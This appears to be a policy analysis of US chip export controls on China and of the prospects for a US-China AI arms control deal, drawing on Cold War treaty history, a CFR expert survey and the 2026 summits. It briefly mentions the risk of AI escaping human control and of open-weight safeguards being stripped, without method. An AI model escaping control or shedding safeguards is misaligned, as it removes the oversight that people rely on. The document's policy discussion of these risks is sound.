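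Doshi thinks China already holds most of those other layers. It has more energy and more engineers, and it makes the phones, computers and other devices on which people will use AI. But it lacks the compute to train and run the best models at scale. He fears that if China gets that compute, the world will end up running on Chinese AI. He probably overstates China's position. In his report, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owns and runs a large AI data centre outside China, so China is also behind in cloud computing abroad. McGuire blames the chip shortage for this too, but a cloud company also needs customers who trust it with their data.

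McGuire agreed that American technology should dominate the world, but he defined the US stack as American chips in American clouds running American models. An Nvidia chip running DeepSeek in an Alibaba data centre helps a rival stack compete.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) starts from a premise similar to Doshi's but reaches the opposite conclusion. Huawei's phones and other devices are already common in much of the world. If its AI chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, many countries would have a strong reason to buy everything from Huawei. Brookings concludes that the United States should sell China good chips, though not the best, so that Chinese firms have less reason to improve their own.

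The disagreement is about whether sales would slow Chinese investment. Horowitz said the theory that they would had failed for every other type of product over the last twenty to thirty years, because Beijing subsidises its own firms until they can undercut foreign ones. Phillips-Robins said Beijing had signalled that it would make companies keep buying from Huawei. These are good reasons to doubt that a few years of sales would make China stop investing. But Brookings' argument requires only that scarcity makes China invest more than it otherwise would, which is probably true. As long as SMIC can't get better tools, though, the extra investment probably helps China less than the missing chips hurt it.

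*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for research. Nvidia had reported a loss of $5.5 billion from the restrictions on the H20. Doshi replied that Nvidia could sell the same chips to American customers, since demand exceeded supply and all the chips came from the same Taiwanese factories. His argument is stronger while the shortage lasts, but if supply catches up with demand, losing the Chinese market will start to cost Nvidia revenue.

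### Renting chips instead of selling them

At the same Council on Foreign Relations briefing, Brandt suggested that if the administration was determined to give China compute, it should rent out the compute. An American cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold. Rented computing time is also harder to pass to the Chinese military unnoticed. Each renewal gives Washington a new chance to bargain, and both the chipmaker and the cloud company earn money. Brandt didn't think either renting or selling would stop China from developing its own chips.

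Renting chips to Chinese labs does more to control how the chips are used than to limit the models the labs can build. A model trained on rented chips is just as good as one trained on chips the developer owns, and the developer keeps it after the lease ends, so McGuire's worry about Chinese labs catching up would remain. The advantages Brandt describes also depend on who rents out the chips. An American cloud company that checks its customers might notice misuse, but a little-known firm in Southeast Asia might not look for it. US officials say that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, used banned chips in Thailand.

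### Chipmaking tools

The critics mostly agree with McGuire about restricting chipmaking equipment. ITIF wants to keep the current restrictions, especially on the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, arguing that it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Phillips-Robins would go further and ban all sales to China of an older type of lithography machine, which only some Chinese companies are now barred from buying.

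In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on 20 November 2025, McGuire (2025) called these tools the most decisive leverage the United States has over China in technology. He said the controls had slowed China but contained serious gaps. The Netherlands and Japan have not fully matched American rules, so advanced Chinese factories can still buy some tools and have them serviced. Because China can create new companies faster than Washington can blacklist them, McGuire wants restrictions that cover the whole country. US rules on foreign-made tools exempt key allies, and he would suspend those exemptions until the allies adopt matching controls.

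ITIF would combine tight controls on tools with looser controls on chips, but that might be hard to sustain. McGuire recalled that allies had asked why they should give up tool sales if China could simply buy the finished chips from America. The United States restricted its own chip sales in October 2022, and the allies then agreed to restrict their tool sales. Phillips-Robins also expects the H200 decision to make allies less cooperative.

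McGuire's plan has a similar weakness. He admitted at the briefing that overriding the Dutch government might be very unpopular. Doing so would also be hard to reconcile with Campbell and Doshi's strategy, which depends on the same allies cooperating willingly on much more than chips.

### Smuggling and the November 2026 rule

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia to its trade blacklist. US officials had been investigating whether Megaspeed supplied Chinese customers with American AI compute. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited a "significant risk" that the seven would divert chips to unauthorised users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

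Huang briefly lost his job because of the case. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. McGuire argued on television that the real problem was Nvidia's sale of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Chinese shell companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' list of his media appearances. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. But Huang said he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

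BIS had released its rule on remote access a week before the blacklisting. The rule limits how much compute Chinese companies can rent abroad. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, which is how Huawei got its processors from TSMC.

Connor Martin, a CFR fellow who works on national security, defended the rule in CFR's *The U.S.-China AI Race Is About Much More than Nvidia*. He urged the administration to keep the rule and consider revoking the licences it had already granted for direct sales. He also warned that the change might not last. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours tighter controls, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favoured selling, still runs the export control system. Trump has said he can't call either of them right or wrong.

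How much the rule matters depends partly on how long the race lasts. Horowitz opposed the H200 sales, but he offered what he thought was their best defence, which is that no single chip is critical if competition over AI lasts a generation. Rhodium describes the opposite view, held by Anthropic among others. If AI systems soon become able to build their successors without human help, whoever is ahead at that point may gain a decisive lead, so even a short delay for China would matter a lot. Huang plays down this possibility and argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's self-reliance.

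Rhodium Group estimated how two policies would affect the US lead over China in compute. In the first, Trump strikes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers, much as Brandt suggested. The US lead peaks at seven times in 2027 and falls to between three and five times by 2030. In the second, Washington enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, and the lead in 2027 is twelve times instead of six. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely.

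Under strict enforcement of export controls, the US lead in 2030 could range from five to seventeen times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself. By then, SMIC's access to chipmaking tools could matter more than Alibaba's access to foreign chips.

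## Arms control history, an expert survey and the prospects for agreement on AI risk

McGuire's second reason for wanting a bigger American lead is that he thinks it is the only responsible way to get China to accept a treaty on dangerous AI. He set out the history behind this view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on 24 September 2026, while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other American developers had warned that humans could soon lose control of advanced AI models, and many Americans wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a safety agreement.

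### McGuire's case against a treaty now

McGuire accepts that the two countries will eventually need an agreement, and he supports talks. But he thinks a deal on how they develop AI is extremely unlikely today. He argues that rivals have signed treaties limiting strategic weapons only at strategic parity (a rough balance of overall strength) or after one side decided that it could not win. Neither is true of AI. American labs are ahead, China still expects to overtake them, and both governments care more about leading than about reducing the risks. He therefore thinks Washington should first convince Beijing that China can't catch up.

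His evidence is eight agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia:

| Agreement | What it did | How McGuire explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963), Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Put the same limits on both sides' nuclear tests | Both had already run a very large number of tests |
| SALT I (1972) | Froze the number of deployed missiles, with the Soviets ahead | It did not limit warheads per missile, where the United States was ahead |
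| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Put the same caps on missile defences | The United States had better technology but the Soviets had deployed more, and Washington thought cheap missiles would overwhelm any defence |
| SALT II (1979), START (1991), New START (2010) | Put the same caps on missiles and other delivery vehicles | The two sides were at parity and stayed there |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Eliminated ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | The Soviet Union had concluded that it could not win |

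The INF Treaty matters most for McGuire's plan, because it shows a weaker rival accepting a bad deal. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, while the United States eliminated 846 missiles and 283 launchers. The treaty also left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was well ahead. McGuire thinks Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had decided by 1987 that his country could not afford to continue the arms race, particularly as American missile defence and precision weapons improved. McGuire wants Xi to reach a similar conclusion about AI.

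### How well the history fits

Parity does not easily explain the 1963 test ban, because the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union that year and Moscow was still trying to catch up. McGuire had offered a better explanation a few months earlier in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He said that US-Soviet negotiations achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments. Nine months later, they signed the test ban and an agreement to set up a hotline.

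The test ban still supports a narrower version of his claim. It stopped tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so both countries could keep developing weapons. Unequal rivals can apparently agree to give up a dangerous practice if doing so won't decide the race. It is harder to refute McGuire's claim that no treaty has ever held back a trailing power's development of a critical technology before that power conceded.

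"Overall" parity doesn't describe the later treaties well either. The Soviet Union was months from collapse when it signed START, and Russia's economy was about a tenth the size of America's when it signed New START. The two sides were equal in long-range nuclear weapons but unequal in most other ways. This suggests that a treaty needs each side to feel it has enough of the weapon in question. A country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from more warheads, so it can accept a limit. Nobody knows whether there is a similar point at which a country would feel it has enough AI. If there isn't, the nuclear record may make an AI treaty look easier to reach than it is.

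An earlier case also supports McGuire's argument, since even a generous offer from the leading country failed while the other side thought it could catch up. *The Path to AI Arms Control* recalls that when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, War Secretary Henry Stimson proposed sharing control of it with Stalin and Churchill. A committee under Dean Acheson then recommended an international authority that would be the only owner of atomic weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the version that Washington put forward in 1946 and tested its own bomb three years later.

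McGuire's rule covers only bilateral treaties on strategic weapons. It leaves out much of arms control, including hotlines, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which was meant to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The closest parallels to what governments are now discussing on AI are in this group. The group also includes a cautionary case, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

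### Checking a treaty on software

The INF Treaty was the first major arms control agreement with binding, intrusive inspections. Before that, the United States and the Soviet Union relied almost entirely on their own intelligence, including satellites that could count missile silos. A trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy in minutes, and its size is a poor guide to what it can do. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) examines the characteristics that make military AI hard to control and proposes steps that could give future agreements a better chance.

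A limit on compute would be easier to check than a limit on what models can do, because large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity. But a Chinese lab can rent chips in another country, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. McGuire worries that a small model on an ordinary computer could eventually do everything that now seems dangerous, and counting chips would not detect such a model.

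McGuire says that an agreement today would be impossible to verify, but that China would comply with one if it were much further behind, because it would fear that America's superior models would detect cheating. He doesn't explain how they would do so. The most likely answer is better hacking and intelligence gathering, but China would have no comparable way to check whether American labs were complying.

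This is also a problem for people who are more optimistic about a deal. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. But a government that is willing to slow down along with its rival may still refuse if it can't tell whether the rival has done so.

### Whether a wider lead would bring China to a deal

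McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's position. Washington could loosen export controls and hope that China keeps its promises, wait for an AI disaster to frighten both sides, or tighten the controls until China sees that it is losing. He calls the last option "maximum pressure" and considers it the only responsible choice. He would combine it with talks strictly limited to safety, excluding export controls. He estimates that tighter controls could increase the US lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months.

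Even if Chinese progress stopped, the American lead would grow by only one month per month, so reaching an eighteen-month lead would take ten months. If Chinese labs kept improving at half the American pace, it would take twenty months. That is a long time to wait if the companies are right that humans could soon lose control of their models.

The bigger difficulty is that Chinese officials have studied the same history. McGuire's best evidence that a losing power will sign an arms control agreement is the INF Treaty, which may be the best-known reason in Beijing for refusing one. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists think great powers use arms control to protect their advantages, and that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the author recalls mentioning US-Soviet nuclear coordination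 to a counterpart in Beijing, who answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants to use pressure, but for a different deal. He argues that China will never accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be prepared to threaten China with throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Under his plan, Washington could withdraw the threat once China agreed, whereas McGuire wants Washington to apply the pressure first and keep the lead it produces. Beijing would have more reason to accept Salib's deal, but Washington would have to give up more.

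Two of McGuire's colleagues make arguments that count against his. Liu thinks that restrictions have already pushed China to become more self-reliant, so more of them could make it race harder. Doshi warns Americans against assuming that China will fall behind, because its economy and industry are so large. Gorbachev gave up partly because his economy was failing, but Xi's is much stronger, and a two-year gap in AI probably wouldn't be enough to convince him that the race was over.

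A large lead could also make the United States less interested in a treaty. McGuire expects China would negotiate even for "modest constraints" on American AI, but he says no leading power has ever given up its overall strategic advantage in such a treaty. The more his policy succeeded, the harder it might be to persuade Washington to accept any limits. Some Americans already reject the idea, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

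### Mallaby's non-proliferation bargain

Sebastian Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2022 but now has doubts about them. He debated the controls with McGuire in March 2026 in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, an episode of his Council on Foreign Relations podcast, The Spillover. Mallaby thinks the United States had to choose between trying to keep advanced AI from China and working with China to keep it from terrorists and rogue states. In his view, it chose the first and so lost the Chinese cooperation it needed for the second.

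Mallaby worries most about open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can switch the models off once people have downloaded them. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, could cut off hackers who were using their closed models in a cyberattack in Mexico. He would copy the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power if they promised not to build a bomb. The United States and China would supply AI to any country that wanted it, on condition that nobody released dangerous open-weight models. Since most other countries depend on one of the two for AI, he thinks they could enforce the rule together.

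McGuire agreed that open-weight models are a serious problem. But he said the Biden administration had considered and rejected joint management with China, because it was riskier than a large American lead and because officials didn't expect China to act in good faith. He pointed out that China didn't join the NPT until 1992. The best open-weight models were Chinese, so in his view the first step was to hold back Chinese AI. He added that the United States hadn't worked out how to regulate such models at home, where limits on publishing them raise free speech questions.

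Mallaby cites as evidence of Chinese interest a recent trip on which academics, company heads and AI lab leaders discussed how to keep models in line with human intentions. The Chinese government has also shown some interest, and published an updated AI safety framework in September 2025. But the people Mallaby met don't negotiate for China. At the only official AI talks under Biden, held in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the two governments expected different conversations, and still advises Washington to reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

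China would also lose a lot under Mallaby's ban. Cheap open-weight models are one of the main ways Chinese companies win users abroad, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed ones. China would therefore lose more than the United States unless Washington offered something in return, and Beijing has asked for chips.

McGuire himself gave the best example of a more modest approach: permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States developed them and quietly cooperated on them with the Russians during the Cold War. Neither country had to give up a weapon, and both benefited if the other's weapons were harder to steal. Labs could share some AI safety methods in the same way, such as tests for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, though they would have to do so without revealing how to build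 a better model.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises McGuire for treating talks on AI risk like an arms control negotiation, in which both sides commit to limits on their models. This is only partly fair. Such limits are McGuire's long-term goal, but he also supports a narrow dialogue now and doesn't expect it to produce limits. The real disagreement is over how much that dialogue can achieve. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the two governments could build on their 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, by extending the principle to biological threats that AI makes worse. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* goes further, proposing that they discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models.

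### CFR's survey on AI in 2035

On 30 July 2026 CFR published Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of what experts expect over the next decade. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, but only 237 people answered every section. CFR recruited respondents by emailing its own members and the members of a network of foreign policy institutes. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project, according to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*.

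Respondents placed the world of 2035 on two scales from 0 to 100. The first was for how many actors could build the most advanced AI, from two or three to dozens. The second was for governance, from all major countries following common, enforced rules to each having its own competing system.

Most respondents were pessimistic about common rules. More than 80 percent scored the coherence of AI governance below 50, on a scale where 100 meant full coherence, and the median was 29. Forty-six percent expected advanced AI to stay concentrated, while 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60 on this question, so an average would reflect few respondents' views. Sixty-one percent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those 65 and older.

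This split matters for a treaty because a deal between Washington and Beijing could cover most of the danger if only two or three actors can build the most advanced AI. If dozens can, the deal would cover much less, and Mallaby's plan would be harder to enforce. The largest group of respondents thought a US-China agreement was the most likely route to a binding multilateral one. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, which fits McGuire's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

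The survey is a good guide to what people in CFR's circle believe, but it is poor evidence of what China will do. Of those who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America and 3 percent (about seven people) were in East Asia and the Pacific. Only 39 percent said they were familiar with the technical side of AI, compared with 73 percent for international relations. The low scores for governance also don't rule out a limited agreement, because "fully coherent" meant common rules enforced in all major countries. Someone who expected a useful US-China deal on biological weapons could still have given a score of 20.

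### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November. Before their first summit, in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named two risks that needed the leaders' attention: AI used as a weapon and AI that escapes human control. The Americans played down export controls. According to a Fudan University account, the US trade representative said they were not a major topic, and Trump first said they hadn't come up.

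The Washington summit in September produced the first formal results. The two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but *Urgent* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, still called it artificial intelligence.

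In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should have at least minimal safeguards but did not define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

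If Bessent's account is accurate, it goes further than McGuire expected. He had written that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one", and that neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other part of its military. But this is one official's description of a conversation, and it leaves open what counts as a major operation. Neither side could easily check whether a human had made a decision or simply approved what a machine recommended.

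McGuire's main prediction has held up so far, since nothing agreed in 2026 limits what either country can build. The summits weaken Mallaby's claim that Washington had to choose between restricting China and working with it. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump. In 2024, people familiar with the Geneva talks said that China had refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls. Beijing now seems willing to talk without that concession, though it gives up very little by talking about AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
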